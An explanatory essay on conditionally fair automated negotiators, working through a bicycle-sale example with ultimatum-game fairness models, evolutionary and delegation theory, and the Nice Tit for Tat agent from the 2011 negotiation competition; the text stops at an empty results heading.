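# Conditionally fair AI negotiators: agents that deal fairly with fair counterparts and resist tough ones

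## What it means for a negotiating agent to be fair on condition

An automated negotiator is a program that bargains on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. The other side, whether a person or another program, is its counterpart. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have brought such programs into ordinary use, and people have already bought and sold through them in a trial called Project Deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, notes that an agent's offers, concessions and acceptances directly set the terms of the contract. It adds that automation can reach suppliers with whom a company could never afford to negotiate one by one. A flaw in the agent then affects all of those contracts.

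Many principals would happily split the gains with a counterpart who does the same, but resent one who squeezes them. A conditionally fair agent follows this attitude by dealing fairly with fair counterparts and staying firm with the rest. Whether a principal can use such an agent without getting worse deals is partly a matter of arithmetic, which the sale of a second-hand bicycle can illustrate.

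### A bicycle and $40 to divide

Suppose a seller would accept as little as $60 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to $100. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale. Their total gain, called the surplus, is $40, and the price only determines how they split it. The fair price is $80, because each side gains $20. At the hard price of $92, the seller gains $32 and the buyer gains $8.

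If the talks fail, the seller keeps a bicycle worth $60 to her, the buyer keeps his money, and neither gains anything. This outcome is the disagreement point, against which both sides measure every offer. Failure here would be an impasse, because a deal would have helped both. If the buyer's limit were $50, walking away would be correct.

In most real sales, neither side can see the other's limit. If the buyer would pay up to $100 and the seller's true minimum were $84, a price of $92 would be an equal split, $8 each. But the buyer cannot tell from the price alone whether the seller is offering an equal split or trying to get more.

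### Why people refuse money

Economists study refusal with the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth and colleagues described in 1982. One player, the proposer, offers a division of a sum of money. The other, the responder, accepts or refuses, and a refusal leaves both with nothing. They play only one round and cannot haggle. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, so a proposer who expects this should offer almost nothing.

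People do not play that way in experiments. In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, Fehr and Schmidt (1999) pooled 875 offers from earlier studies and found that 71 percent gave the responder between 40 and 50 percent of the sum, while fewer than 4 percent gave less than a fifth. Responders frequently refused the low offers. In one Indonesian experiment, most proposers offered close to half even though the stake equalled three months' income. A seller who names $92, take it or leave it, is playing this game and offering the buyer one fifth.

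A fairness preference is a principal's willingness to give up some gain to avoid an unequal or unkind deal. Fehr and Schmidt put the unequal part into a formula. If a person gains *x* and the other side gains *y*, the person's satisfaction is

*U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)*

The weight α measures how much a person dislikes coming out behind, and β measures how much he dislikes coming out ahead. In the model, β lies between 0 and 1 and is no larger than α. At a price of $92, the buyer gains $8 and the seller gains $32, so the buyer's satisfaction is 8 − 24α. Walking away gives him 0, so if α is greater than 1/3, rejecting the deal is rational given his preferences.

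By the same reasoning, a responder with any given α accepts a share of the surplus only if it is at least α/(1 + 2α). Fehr and Schmidt assumed a rough distribution of α in the population to fit the ultimatum results, and it translates into bicycle prices as follows.

| Weight α | Assumed part of the population | Smallest acceptable share of the surplus | Highest price the buyer accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
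| 0 | 30% | none | $100 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 1/4 | $90 |
| 1 | 30% | 1/3 | $86.67 |
| 4 | 10% | 4/9 | $82.22 |

On these figures, 70 percent of buyers refuse $92. A seller who demands it expects to gain 0.3 × $32, or $9.60, less than half of the $20 she would get for certain at $80. If she cares only about money, her best single offer is $86.67, which nine in ten buyers accept and which earns her $24 on average. The threat of refusal therefore brings her price most of the way down to the fair one, but she still gains a little by asking for more.

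The distribution is crude, as its inventors admit, and it comes from experiments in which both players knew both payoffs. Refusal also works only where it can affect the outcome. A buyer who turns down a price of $92 when other buyers are waiting just loses the bicycle. In market experiments by Alvin Roth and colleagues, nine proposers competed for one responder, and within about six rounds the responder was taking practically everything. Fehr and Schmidt explain this without assuming that the players had stopped caring about fairness. In their account, no single proposer could prevent the unequal outcome, so each did better by outbidding the rest.

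In *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, Rabin (1993) starts from the observation that people give up money to help those who are kind to them and to punish those who are unkind, but less readily as the cost rises. He suggests that most people would refuse ten cents out of a dollar, while the vast majority would take $1 million out of $10 million. He measures a player's kindness by taking what that player gives the other, subtracting the midpoint of what the player could have given, and dividing by the range. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $100, and the seller can leave him a gain of anything from $0 to $40, so the midpoint is $20. At a price of $92 he gains $8, and her kindness is (8 − 20)/40, or −0.3. At $70 he gains $30, and her kindness is +0.25.

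Under the first formula, a buyer resents a price of $92 equally whether the seller chose it or a price list forced it on her. Rabin's model treats a seller with no choice as neither kind nor unkind, so an agent that follows it has to judge what the counterpart could have offered, which is much harder to observe than the price.

### Three ways to build the agent

An always-fair agent proposes $80 but accepts a worse price rather than lose the sale if the counterpart will not move. An always-tough agent insists on $32 of the $40 against every counterpart, which means a price of $92 as a seller and $68 as a buyer. A conditionally fair agent agrees to $80 but refuses the always-tough agent's price. The gains below, with the buyer's listed first, assume that no agent changes its strategy.

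| Buyer's agent | Always-fair seller | Always-tough seller | Conditionally fair seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fair | $20, $20 | $8, $32 | $20, $20 |
| Always tough | $32, $8 | $0, $0 | $0, $0 |
| Conditionally fair | $20, $20 | $0, $0 | $20, $20 |

The middle column shows a disadvantage of conditional fairness. Against a seller's agent that never concedes, the conditionally fair buyer gets nothing, while the always-fair one gets $8. Refusing loses the buyer money in a single sale, but it gives the seller less reason to be tough, because a tough agent earns her $32 from an always-fair buyer and nothing from a conditionally fair one. An agent is exploitable if a counterpart gains by demanding more than a fair share from it, and of these three only the always-fair agent is exploitable. If the seller has to choose her agent before she knows which of these two kinds of buyer she will meet,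 a tough agent earns her less on average than a fair one once more than three in eight buyers are conditionally fair and the rest are always fair.

*Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) compares generosity with refusal in a mathematical model. A hundred human proposers and a hundred human receivers play ultimatum games in which an offer is either a half or a tenth, and the modelled humans tend to copy whoever earns more in their own role. The researchers then added AI agents with fixed behaviour. When copying depended only weakly on earnings, a single AI receiver that refused anything below half brought both groups to full fairness, whereas a single AI proposer that always offered half left the human receivers only partly fair. When copying followed earnings closely, generous proposers had no effect, and it took about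 58 strict receivers to bring both groups to full fairness. Generous proposers are less effective because they offer half even to receivers who would accept a tenth, so no receiver gains by learning to refuse a tenth.

Song and colleagues' most effective agent was a proposer that predicts each receiver's threshold, the least they will accept, and offers half only to those who would refuse less. Spreading fairness took fewer of these proposers than strict receivers. But the proposer spreads fairness by offering less than half to receivers who would accept it, which a fair-minded principal would be unlikely to ask for. They also assume that the proposer knows every receiver's threshold in advance.

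All of this depends on the buyer really being willing to refuse. If the seller asks for $92, a buyer who cares only about money is better off taking the remaining $8 than refusing, and a seller who expects that will ask for $92. The buyer needs a commitment, a rule that he or his agent cannot drop later, even when dropping it would earn him more. He can make one by handing the decision to a program. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, cites evidence that people act more fairly in bargaining games through a programmed agent, and suggests that the program keeps them from changing course in the heat of the game. The review also cites work in which delegation made people more selfish, and even led them to cheat. Commitment is just as useful to tough negotiators, because a buyer who can see that the seller's agent cannot go below $92 has to choose between $8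 and nothing.

### Reciprocity and patience

Two sides that expect to meet again have another reason to deal fairly. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. The bicycle sale differs slightly because a buyer who gives in to a tough seller still gains $8, more than he would get by being tough in return, so toughness is harder to resist in bargaining than in the dilemma.

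In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1984) reported two computer tournaments in which submitted programs played the prisoner's dilemma against one another repeatedly. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit-for-tat, won both. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the other program's previous move. Because it never defects first, it can never outscore the program it is playing, but it earned the highest total across all opponents by drawing cooperation out of most of them. Axelrod credited successful programs with four properties: they avoided needless conflict, retaliated promptly against unprovoked defection, forgave afterwards, and behaved clearly enough for the other side to adapt to them.

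That result may not generalize as widely as its fame suggests. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) restored the 63 original programs and ran the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63 percent of the runs. A program by Otto Borufsen won another 31 percent. It plays much like tit-for-tat, but it can break out of mutual retaliation, and every 25 moves it checks whether the opponent looks random or mostly hostile. They also found that the original field especially favoured tit-for-tat, and that several lesser-known entries did well against more varied opponents or when moves sometimes went wrong.

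Reciprocity works only on players who care enough about the future. The usual measure is the discount factor, γ, where a payoff in the next round counts for γ times as much as the same payoff now. γ can also be read as the chance that there will be a next round. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) calculates how large γ must be before a player facing tit-for-tat does best to cooperate throughout.

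Against tit-for-tat, cooperating for ever is worth 3/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Defecting for ever brings 5 once and then 1 in every later round, which is worse than cooperating when γ is above 1/2. Alternating is more tempting. The player defects and gets 5, then cooperates and gets 0 while tit-for-tat retaliates, and then repeats the cycle. This is worth 5/(1 − γ²), which beats steady cooperation when γ is below 2/3. At γ = 0.6, steady cooperation is worth 7.5 and alternating 7.81; at γ = 0.8, they are worth 15 and 13.89. Grim trigger, a harsher rule that answers one defection by defecting for ever, needs a γ of only 1/2 to sustain cooperation, but it never recovers from a misunderstanding.

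Under the second tournament's announced rule, each game had only a 0.35 percent chance of ending after any move, so future moves counted almost as much as the present one. Similarly, *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which two programs that learn by trial and error come to cooperate when they retain past experience and give weight to future rewards. Two companies that trade every month may well exceed the 2/3 threshold, but strangers negotiating the sale of a bicycle will not. Any pressure on those strangers to be fair has to come from elsewhere, such as a reputation or a rule that the other side can check beforehand.

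Rabin's kind of reciprocity differs from tit-for-tat, although the behaviour can look identical. Fehr and Fischbacher, in *Why social preferences matter*, distinguish the two by expected benefit. A tit-for-tat player retaliates in repeated dealings for the sake of future gain, while a person with a taste for reciprocity retaliates against a hostile act even when he will gain nothing by it. Such a person may refuse $92 from a stranger, and an agent that represents him faithfully would have to do the same.

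### Two ways of losing out

The simplest way for a principal to lose out is financially. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* takes this view and examines whether agents advance their principals' economic interests. By that measure, a conditionally fair buyer's agent that refuses a price of $92 has lost its principal $8.

But a principal can also get less of what he or she values. If an agent buys the bicycle at $92 for a buyer with α = 0.5, he gains $8 but values the deal at 8 − 12 = −4, which is worse than no deal. A seller can also be less satisfied with a higher price. Fehr and Schmidt assign a weight of β = 0.6 to 40 percent of people. A seller with that weight values $92 at 32 − 14.4 = 17.6 and the fair price at 20, so an agent that gets her $92 makes her $12 richer but less satisfied. Rabin argues that unkind treatment lowers a person's well-being by more than the money lost, and that revenge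 only partly makes up for it. There may be wider effects too. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of AI help in multi-party trading, cites evidence that human traders keep to fairness norms that limit the total surplus, and that these norms may sustain cooperation and trust.

The second measure is easy to abuse, since any agent that loses a sale can claim to have acted on principle. It applies only when the principal actually has the preference. For the 30 percent of buyers in the table with α = 0, refusing at $92 only loses them $8.

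Axelrod's four properties suggest four questions about any design for such an agent. The first is how the agent treats a fair counterpart. An agent that stalls or squeezes a seller who asks for $80 is simply tough. The second is whether a seller gains by being tough with it, which depends on what she can expect from opening at $92 and staying there, compared with $80. The third is how much is lost through its mistakes and disagreements. The seller whose minimum really is $84 is asking for an equal split at $92, and an agent that mistakes her for a tough one destroys a fair deal. The fourth is whether the counterpart can see or verify the agent's rule. A seller who does not know that the agent will refuse $92 has no reason to ask for less.

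## When fair-minded delegates survive competition: a model of the ultimatum game

Unless refusals change what sellers ask for, a buyer's agent that refuses $92 earns no more than one that accepts it. Whether they do depends on how many agents refuse and what sellers can see. A small model of the bicycle market shows how these two factors interact.

### Refusers and accepters

Suppose many sellers each meet one buyer, with limits of $60 and $100 as before. Sellers care only about money and name a single price, either $80 or $92. Each buyer sends an agent, which economists call a delegate. Some agents, the refusers, turn down $92, while the accepters take either price. New buyers choose whichever kind has earned more, so that kind spreads. Earnings include only dollars, not any satisfaction a buyer gets from refusing.

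If sellers can see an agent's type, they quote $80 to refusers and $92 to accepters. Refusers earn $20 and accepters $8, so buyers switch to refusers until no accepters are left.

If sellers cannot see types, they must base their price on the share of refusers in the market, *p*. The hard price earns a seller 32 × (1 − *p*) on average, which is more than the $20 from a fair price when *p* is below 3/8, the same threshold as before. With 30 percent refusers, she averages $22.40 at the hard price, so all sellers ask for it. Refusers then earn nothing, accepters earn $8, and refusers die out. With 50 percent refusers, the hard price earns her only $16, so all sellers ask for the fair price of $80 and all buyers earn $20.

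Even in that second market, refusers earn no more than accepters, because the refusals keep the price fair for both groups. If one seller in twenty asks for $92 regardless, out of stubbornness or by mistake, refusers average $19.00 and accepters $19.40, since only refusers forgo the gains from those sales. Buyers then drift towards accepters, and once refusers fall below 3/8 of the market, every seller moves to $92.

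Suppose a seller recognises an agent's type with probability *r*, perhaps because some programs publish their source code, and quotes $92 to any agent whose type she doesn't recognise. A refuser earns 20*r* on average and an accepter earns $8 either way. If *r* exceeds 0.4, even a lone refuser earns more than the accepters around it, so refusers spread. Once refusers make up more than 3/8 of the market, sellers also quote $80 to agents whose type they don't recognise. Accepters then earn 20 − 12*r* on average and refusers earn $20. At that stage, even if one seller in twenty is stubborn, a recognition rate of about 3.5 percent keeps refusers ahead, far below the 40 percent they need to spread when rare.

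Both thresholds depend on how greedy the hard price is.

| Hard price | Buyer's gain at that price | Share of refusers that deters sellers who cannot see types | Recognition rate above which a lone refuser gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| $84 | $16 | 17% | 80% |
| $92 | $8 | 37.5% | 40% |
| $98 | $2 | 47% | 10% |

A lone buyer has little reason to refuse $84, because he gives up $16 for the chance of gaining $4 more. Refusing $98 costs him only $2. But deterring the higher price takes more refusers, because the seller earns more from each buyer who accepts. These figures are for refusers who always refuse, although an agent could refuse only some of the time.

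### Selection on preferences

The bicycle model uses the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992. In a standard evolutionary model, each player inherits a fixed behaviour. In the indirect version, players inherit preferences, such as a taste for revenge, and act rationally on them, but they multiply according to their material payoff alone. This suits delegates because a principal decides what the agent should pursue, the agent chooses its moves, and other principals look at how much it earned.

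Güth and Yaari assumed that players can recognise each other's preferences, which corresponds to *r* = 1 in the bicycle market. In a follow-up, *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives* (1995), Güth argued that players inclined to return harm can be more successful than others, even though retaliation comes too late to prevent the harm. He allowed for both complete and incomplete information.

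Huck and Oechssler (1998), in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, doubt that players can usually recognise types, because every responder has a reason to imitate the vengeful ones. In the bicycle market, an accepter could announce that it refuses $92. A seller does best to believe such announcements until more than 5/8 of the agents making them are bluffing. Up to that point, bluffers and real refusers are all offered $80, so nothing limits the number of bluffers. Beyond it, sellers do best to ignore the announcement and must again guess who would refuse $92.

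### How refusers can survive unseen

Huck and Oechssler proved that refusers can spread even when nobody recognises them. In their model, each player in a population plays every other player twice, once as proposer and once as responder. A proposer can offer half or a small share. Players know how many refusers there are but not who they are. A player's type affects only what it accepts, and all players maximise money as proposers.

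If an equal share is worth 1 and a low offer is worth ε, refusers earn more than accepters in any population smaller than 2/ε, as long as someone still makes low offers. In the bicycle case, the equal share is a gain of $20 and the hard price leaves a gain of $8, so ε is 0.4 and the population has to be smaller than five. The totals below are for four traders, each of whom tries to sell one bicycle to each of the others and buy one from each of them.

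| Refusers among the four | Each refuser earns | Each accepter earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | n/a | $120 |
| 1 | $96 | $88 |
| 2 | $104 | $96 |
| 3 | $120 | $120 |
| 4 | $120 | n/a |

A lone refuser among four traders sells three bicycles at $92 and buys none, which earns it $96. Each accepter earns $64 from only two sales and $24 from three purchases, or $88 in total. Refusing leaves the refuser $24 worse off than it would have been as an accepter, but it costs each of the others $32, so the refuser comes out ahead of them. Since selection depends on relative success, refusers multiply. Once there are three, all four traders ask for $80. In a group of six, a lone refuser would earn $160 and each accepter $168, so refusers would disappear.

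A principal wants dollars rather than a lead over the neighbours, so this is less encouraging than it looks. Huck and Oechssler point out that punishing others always costs something in absolute terms. In the group of four, though, only the first refuser loses money by switching. The next accepter to switch goes from $88 to $104, and the one after that from $96 to $120, because the other traders know the group's composition and adjust their prices. Huck and Oechssler call this knowledge a demanding assumption. The traders also end up with the same $120 they started with, since each buys as often as it sells. A move to fair prices would enrich only those who buy more often than they sell.

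The main theorem extends the result to large populations divided into groups. Successful groups grow and split when they reach a maximum size, and players occasionally change type or group at random. If the maximum size is below 2/ε, players make fair offers almost all the time in the long run. With larger groups, some groups may end up fair while others consist entirely of accepters who also make low offers. The theorem covers groups of up to 19 players when the hard price is $98, but a website with thousands of strangers and a hard price of $92 is far outside its range.

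The result also depends on sellers adjusting their offers. Huck and Oechssler show that it reverses if players inherit fixed moves instead of preferences. If everyone offers half and refuses less, players who offer half but accept anything earn just as much, so they can spread by chance. Once there are enough of them, players who make low offers can invade. Going back requires two separate chance changes, the appearance of a player who refuses low offers and of one who offers half, because a refuser lowers greedy proposers' earnings but doesn't change their offers. A seller's agent programmed to ask for $92 whatever the market does is a fixed player of this kind.

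Only one half of conditional fairness survives in this model, the resistance to tough counterparts. Huck and Oechssler attribute the equal splits entirely to the fear of rejection, and their vengeful players would underpay anyone who let them. Berninghaus, Korth and Napel (2007), in *Reciprocity*, reach a similar conclusion by giving players the same preferences in the ultimatum game and the dictator game, in which the recipient cannot refuse. A strong preference for reciprocity evolves, but little interest in equality as such. By the same logic, a seller's agent that recognises an accepter and still asks for $80 gives up $12 on the sale, so selection works against it.

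### What changes when preferences are visible

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya studied the general question in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), for two-player games in which players may have any preferences. If players can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that it wastes none of the possible gains. If they can't, it must be a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In that case, every strict equilibrium, in which a player who changes strategy alone does worse, is stable.

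This favours the hard price when types are hidden. If all sellers ask for $92 and all buyers accept it, a seller who switches to $80 loses $12 and a buyer who refuses loses $8, so the equilibrium is strict. The fair equilibrium is not strict, because when all sellers ask for $80, a buyer who would refuse $92 loses nothing by becoming willing to accept it.

Visibility does not guarantee the fair price either. A sale at $92 is as efficient as one at $80, since both produce a surplus of $40. Suppose every agent insists on $92 when selling, even to a known refuser, and accepts $92 when buying. Each earns $40 from one sale and one purchase. A refuser that enters this market earns $32 from its sale and nothing as a buyer, even though everyone can see that it is a refuser. The refusers in the bicycle model did well because the sellers were flexible, and they lose that advantage against sellers who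 can commit to $92.

Dekel and colleagues also found that a strict equilibrium can stop being stable if players have any chance, however small, of receiving a signal that fully reveals the other side's preferences. This exception concerns inefficient equilibria, so it does not by itself make a price of $92 unstable. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, shows that if the signal is almost uninformative, all strict equilibria remain stable no matter how often players receive it.

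### Delegates with secret instructions

Economists have also asked when someone benefits from hiring a delegate to bargain under a contract that the other side cannot see. Michael Katz showed in 1991 that secret contracts leave the set of Nash equilibria unchanged. But in the bicycle sale, both prices can be Nash equilibrium outcomes. The $80 outcome depends on the threat to refuse $92, and a delegate might make that threat believable.

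*Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) analyzes an ultimatum game in which a low offer gives the proposer $5 and the responder $1, and a high offer reverses the amounts. The responder can hire a tough delegate, whose contract rewards her for refusing the low offer, or a weak one, whose contract rewards her for accepting anything. The proposer can see whether there is a delegate, but not which kind. He makes the high offer if he thinks the chance of a tough one is at least 4/5. The game has two kinds of equilibrium. In one, the responder does not hire anyone, because a proposer who met a delegate would probably assume she was weak. In the other, the responder hires a delegate who is very likely tough, and the proposer makes the high offer.

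Koçkesen and Ok think the second kind is more reasonable. Hiring costs money, and a responder has little reason to pay for a delegate who does what he would do himself, so a proposer who meets a delegate should conclude that the delegate is tough. The argument is weaker for software, because a buyer may use an agent just to save time, and then its presence reveals little about its instructions.

An experiment with human players also went against the inference. *Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) found that responders who used an unobserved delegate received a smaller share, because proposers thought delegates were more willing to accept tough offers. Proposers who used delegates received a larger share. An agent that refuses $92 but looks like an ordinary shopping assistant could have the same problem as the responders, and its principal would lose sales without seeing a better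 price.

*Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) describes situations in which unobserved delegation helps, even though the players could have played the game themselves. The benefit depends on whether the principal gives the delegate incentives or direct instructions, whether the game may be repeated, and how likely the other side is to observe the arrangement. When both sides can use delegates, the theory rules out few outcomes. According to *Unobservable contracts as precommitments*, secret contracts can then support any Nash equilibrium outcome that gives both players more than they could guarantee themselves. In the bicycle sale, the $80 outcome qualifies because each player gains $20, while the buyer could guarantee himself only $8 and the seller could guarantee herself nothing.

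All of these arguments except Fershtman and Gneezy's experiment assume that the delegate's rule stays in place once the offer arrives. *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2008) examines what happens if the principal and delegate can change the contract at that point. If the contract can depend on everything that happens in the game, the delegate's threat to reject a high price is no longer credible. If the seller asks for $92, the buyer and his delegate both gain by agreeing to accept, so a seller who foresees this asks for $92.

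The threat can survive if the principal cannot see the seller's offer. To adapt their example, suppose a delegate keeps whatever the purchase gains but owes the buyer $20 if she buys and $6 if she does not. At $80 the purchase gains $20, which covers what she owes, so she buys. At $92 she would lose $12 by buying and only $6 by refusing, so she refuses. Both would be better off if the buyer accepted $10 instead of $20 for a purchase at $92. But because he cannot see the price, he believes that the seller asked for $80 and that the delegate wants to keep the difference. He turns her down, and she refuses the seller's offer.

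This trick does not work in every game, but it points to a practical problem for software agents, because many people would want an agent to show them each offer before rejecting it. If the buyer cares only about money, he will overrule the refusal and take his $8, so the seller can ignore the agent's rule. He has no reason to overrule it if he really prefers no deal to a bad one.

### Fair offers from trial and error

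Fair offers can also arise among learners with no preference for fairness. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding fairness*, simulated two players who repeatedly played the ultimatum game with each other and alternated roles. The players learned through Q-learning, in which a program keeps a score for each possible move and updates it after seeing the result. The scores depended on what both players had done in the previous round, and the only reward was money.

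Both players nearly always settled on equal splits when they retained past experience and gave heavy weight to future rewards. Forgetful or short-sighted players usually settled on low offers that the responder accepted. Fair offers also became less common as the low offer got closer to an equal split. With a discount factor of 0.9 and slow forgetting, almost all offers were fair when the low offer was 10 percent of the money, about four in five were fair at 25 percent, and about half were fair at 45 percent. The table of hard prices above has a similar pattern, since a lone buyer gains least by resisting an offer that is already close to fair.

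In one typical setting, the players spent about the first 60,000 rounds abandoning moves that led to failed deals or poor returns. After that, a responder that had been accepting low offers would sometimes start to demand half. If the proposer gave in, the fair split persisted; otherwise, the responder went back to accepting the low offer, and that outcome persisted. The same learning rule could therefore produce either a firm agent or a compliant one.

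Zheng and colleagues conclude that fairness needs no outside cause such as reputation. Their results held when roles were fixed or random, and when players were spread over a grid. But in the two-player version, each player faces the same counterpart in the next round and may get a better offer, so these simulations are better evidence for reciprocity between patient partners than for refusing offers from strangers.

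Principals who choose an agent because it earned well for someone else are learning by imitation, as the modelled humans did in Song and colleagues' simulations. The later review by Zheng and colleagues cites behavioural experiments in which imitation accounted for about 62 percent of strategic choices, so other kinds of learning may explain many of the rest. In a market for software agents, programs could learn by trial and error while their users copy one another's choice of program.

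### Hidden limits and more than one issue

In the bicycle model, every seller has the same minimum of $60. Suppose instead that some have a minimum of $84, which makes $92 an equal split. A refuser loses these sales even if every seller can see that it is a refuser. If such sellers make up a share *q* of the market, a visible refuser earns $20 × (1 − *q*) on average and an accepter still earns $8, so refusing earns less than accepting when *q* is above 0.6.

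Most negotiations also cover more than a price. Suppose the seller asks for $92 but includes a lock that costs her $5 and is worth $15 to the buyer. He now gains $23 and she gains $27, which is close to an equal split of a larger surplus, but an agent that refuses every price of $92 would turn the offer down. To judge the offer, the agent has to estimate what the lock is worth to each side. Even if the agent's rule is published, a seller has to guess those estimates to predict its answer.

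## Nice Tit for Tat: an agent that matches concessions

Nice Tit for Tat is a program designed to handle offers like the one with the lock. It estimates what the counterpart wants and answers each concession with one of its own, instead of refusing a fixed list of prices. Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker built it for the 2011 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, a tournament in which research teams' programs bargain with one another, and describe how they did so in *A Tit for Tat Negotiation Strategy for Real-Time Bilateral Negotiations* (2013).

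*Evaluating practical negotiating agents* (Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues, 2013) sets out the competition's rules. Two programs took turns making offers for up to three minutes. Most scenarios covered several issues, such as the brand, hard disk and monitor of a laptop. Each program had its own preferences, hidden from the other, which gave every possible deal a score between 0 and 1. If the programs failed to agree, both scored zero, and in some scenarios a deal lost value over time. Eighteen teams entered and eight reached the final, including the Delft team with Nice Tit for Tat.

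### Concessions that are not price cuts

Earlier programs copied price moves. In 1998, Peyman Faratin, Carles Sierra and Nicholas Jennings described several such tactics, including one that copies the dollar amount of the counterpart's last move and one that copies its percentage. If a seller comes down from $100 to $92, a buyer's agent that has offered $60 raises its offer to $68 under the first rule and to about $65 under the second.

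NegMAS, a software library for simulating negotiations, includes a tactic of this kind called *NaiveTitForTatNegotiator*. It needs no learned model of the counterpart. Its source code instead imports a zero-sum model, which treats any gain for one side as a loss for the other. This is correct for the price of a bicycle, because the seller loses each dollar that the buyer saves.

Copying price moves is no longer correct once the deal includes the lock, which is worth more to the buyer than it costs the seller. If she adds the lock and leaves the price alone, an agent that copies price moves registers no concession and offers nothing back. An agent that takes the lock into account has to decide whether she conceded $5, which is her cost, or $15, which is his benefit. It also has to decide whether to measure its own concession by what the buyer loses or by what the seller gains, so there are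 four possible ways to reciprocate. Baarslag and colleagues measure both concessions by their effect on the agent's own side, since an agent knows its principal's preferences and can only guess at the counterpart's.

The agent still needs to estimate what the lock costs the seller to repay her concession well. It can give up $15 of the buyer's gain by handing back the lock or by offering $15 more. Handing back the lock saves the seller only $5, while the higher price gives her the full $15, so the higher price is the better offer.

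Measuring concessions by the buyer's gain also protects him from false ones. If a seller comes down from $140 to $120, but both prices are worse for the buyer than no deal, an agent that copies price changes still raises its offer by up to $20. An agent that measures the buyer's gain does not count the drop as a concession. The drawback is that it counts some sincere concessions as small. If the seller offers a delivery that costs her $10 but is worth only $2 to the buyer, the agent treats it as a $2 concession.

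### One round, step by step

After each offer, the agent uses Bayesian learning to update its estimate of the counterpart's preferences. It starts with several hypotheses and shifts probability towards those that best predict the offers it sees. Suppose the agent initially thinks the lock is equally likely to cost the seller $5 or $20. If a seller would include a $5 lock in 60 percent of her early offers and a $20 lock in 20 percent, one offer with the lock raises the probability that it costs $5 from 50 to 75 percent. A second raises it to 90 percent.

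The agent then measures how much the counterpart has conceded. The designers considered a simple version that gives up exactly as much as it receives, but rejected it as far too nice. If the counterpart's offer were worth 0.5 to the agent, the agent would give up 0.5 in return and settle for a deal worth half the maximum. Many of the competition's scenarios offered both sides much better deals.

The agent therefore aims for its estimate of the Nash point, the deal at which the product of the two sides' gains is largest. For the bicycle alone, this is the fair price of $80, where the product is 20 × 20 = 400. At $92 it is 8 × 32 = 256. With the lock included, the surplus is $50 and the Nash point is a price of $90, which gives each side $25. If the counterpart's offer is 70 percent of the way to the Nash point, the agent makes an offer that is also 70 percent of the way there, from the other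 side.

The Nash point is not always an equal split. The Nice or Die scenario in the 2011 final had only three possible deals. One gave both sides a utility of 0.3, and each of the other two gave one side 1 and its opponent 0.16. The product of the utilities is 0.09 for the equal deal and 0.16 for either unequal one, so an agent that aims for the Nash point has to favour an unequal deal.

Once the agent knows how much to give up, it looks for offers that give up about that much and tries to pick the one that is best for the counterpart according to its model. At this step, it would raise the price and keep the lock.

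Finally, Nice Tit for Tat decides whether to accept the counterpart's latest offer. An agent that accepts early may miss a better offer, but one that waits too long may get no deal, as Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker explain in *Effective Acceptance Conditions in Real-time Automated Negotiation*. *Accepting Optimally in Automated Negotiation with Incomplete Information* illustrates the problem with a counterpart that makes random offers, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, with two more to come before the deadline. The last offer is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should accept the next-to-last one only if it is worth more than 0.5. That plan yields 0.625 on average, so the agent should accept the current offer if it is worth more than that.

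Real counterparts are harder to predict, so Nice Tit for Tat uses a rule of thumb called ACcombi. It accepts any offer that is better for itself than the one it was about to make. Otherwise, when time is short, it accepts an offer if it does not expect a better one before the deadline.

### A seller who concedes and a seller who barely moves

In the exchanges below, the buyer's agent has correctly estimated the fair price at $80. It opens at $60, and both sellers open at $100.

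| Round | Conceding seller asks | Agent answers | Stubborn seller asks | Agent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $60 | $100 | $60 |
| 2 | $94 | $66 | $98 | $62 |
| 3 | $88 | $72 | $96 | $64 |
| 4 | $84 | $76 | $94 | $66 |
| 5 | $80 | accepts | $92 | $68 |

The conceding seller gets the fair price. A seller who opened at $80 would get it even faster, because she would already be at the Nash point. An agent that copies price moves would treat that seller badly, because it would make no concessions if she stayed at $80.

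With the stubborn seller, the two sides are still $24 apart after five rounds. If the agent only matched concessions, the talks would end in an impasse and she would earn nothing by holding out. But under the ACcombi rule, the agent accepts a price of $92 as the deadline approaches, because it has no reason to expect a better one. A seller who knows the rule can therefore wait out the earlier rounds.

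The outcome also depends on the estimate of $80. If the agent wrongly believes that the seller's minimum is $72, it calculates a fair price of $86 and accepts that, which costs the buyer $6. Entrants in the competition did not face this problem, because every impasse was worth zero to both sides. They had to learn which issues mattered to the counterpart, but not the least it would accept.

### Results in the 2011 competition

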